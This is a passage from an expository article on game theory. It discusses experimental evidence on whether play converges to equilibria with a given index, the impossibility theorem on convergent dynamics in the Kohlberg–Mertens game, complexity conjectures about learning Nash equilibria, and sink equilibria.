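| Cox and Walker (1998): two firms choose how much to produce | both firms produce, index −1 | play generally converged, but not to this equilibrium |
| Friedman (1996) and later runs: Hawk–Dove–Bourgeois, a game about conflict over a resource | index 0 | no convergence to it in 46 half-runs |
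| Crockett and colleagues (2011): a market with two goods | equal division of the gains, index −1 | prices moved towards the unequal equilibria, which some of the experimenters had not expected |

In another experiment (Cooper et al., 1990), seven groups of eleven people each played a different coordination game for 22 rounds. Every group converged to a pure equilibrium, though sometimes to one that was worse for everybody than another equilibrium.

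This is good evidence against equilibria with index −1, but much weaker evidence that index +1 is useful as a positive criterion. In the coordination games, only the pure equilibria are stable under natural dynamics, so the simpler rule that people settle on strict equilibria makes the same prediction. The experiments were also short, often 10 to 30 rounds, and slow movement away from an unstable equilibrium can look like convergence to it.

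Signalling games provide a possible counterexample to the principle. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt induced players to reach an equilibrium like the index-0 equilibrium of Beer-Quiche, in which both types have quiche. When later experimenters extended play to 30 rounds, the unexpected message remained about as common as it had been in rounds 9 to 12. McLennan suggests that such an outcome could last if receivers come to believe that anyone who sends the unexpected message is confused, and if experience keeps confirming this belief. He accepts that the principle may fail in such cases and presents it as a guide to what usually happens.

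A unique equilibrium always passes the test, yet people do not always converge to it. In some experiments with rock-paper-scissors, behaviour cycled persistently. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues (2015) varied the payoffs while the index remained +1, and found that behaviour was further from equilibrium when players gained less from a win than they lost from a defeat.

The first claim also faces the theoretical objection that people who understood an adjustment process would try to exploit it instead of following it. McLennan notes that the only process fully consistent with rational expectations is going to equilibrium immediately, which gives no reason to reject equilibria with index −1. The case for the principle therefore depends on people being less than fully rational when they adjust.

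### A game in which no dynamics converges

The loop of equilibria in the Kohlberg–Mertens game fails the Euler characteristic test, so it is not asymptotically stable under any natural process. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same game to prove a result that does not assume players move towards higher payoffs.

A continuous deterministic process that never moves away from an equilibrium once play is exactly there converges, in the sense used here, if there is a continuous function V of the players' profile that falls along every path until play reaches an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria in a component. No such process converges in this sense in the Kohlberg–Mertens game.

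To see why, we can stretch a disc across the loop, since the set of profiles is convex, and let every point of the disc move according to the process. The edge stays where it is because it consists of equilibria. If the process converges, the whole disc eventually lies inside a thin tube around the loop. But a disc whose edge runs once around the loop has to cover the hole in the middle, and the tube leaves that hole open, so no such process exists.

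The theorem depends on this strict notion of convergence. Milionis and colleagues describe a process on a disc in which all points move upwards and stop at the edge. Every path converges to a point on the edge, but some paths start beside the bottom of the edge and travel to the top. No function V can fall along such a path and also have the same value all around the edge.

The theorem fails for nondegenerate games. We can choose any equilibrium, even one with index −1, and let the players move straight towards it, slowing to a stop if they meet another equilibrium on the way. This process does not contradict the Euler characteristic test, because it is not natural. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, players near (L, ℓ) would have to lower their own payoffs to reach the mixed equilibrium.

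The problem partly remains even if we ask only for approximate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that, for every game in a set of positive volume near the Kohlberg–Mertens game, no process both converges to approximate equilibria and is at rest at all of them. The theorem does not cover random processes. Players who keep jumping to random profiles will eventually come close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

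Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle in nondegenerate games is computation. If a process heads straight towards an equilibrium, a single step reveals a line that contains the equilibrium, and an efficient algorithm can then find it on that line. Computing one step is therefore as hard as finding an equilibrium. They conjecture that if every game had a convergent process with efficiently computable steps, equilibria could be found efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. The conjecture remains open, and they show that a common method of proof is unlikely to settle it.

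Some researchers therefore look for predictions that need not be equilibria. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of pure profiles that players can move between, but not leave, if each move must benefit the player who makes it. In the three-player game with the tiny bonus for matching, the six pure profiles on the loop form such a set, although the game's only Nash equilibrium is the completely mixed one. In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved the conjecture that sink equilibria correspond one to one to the *attractors* of the replicator dynamics, the sets on which play settles in the long run.
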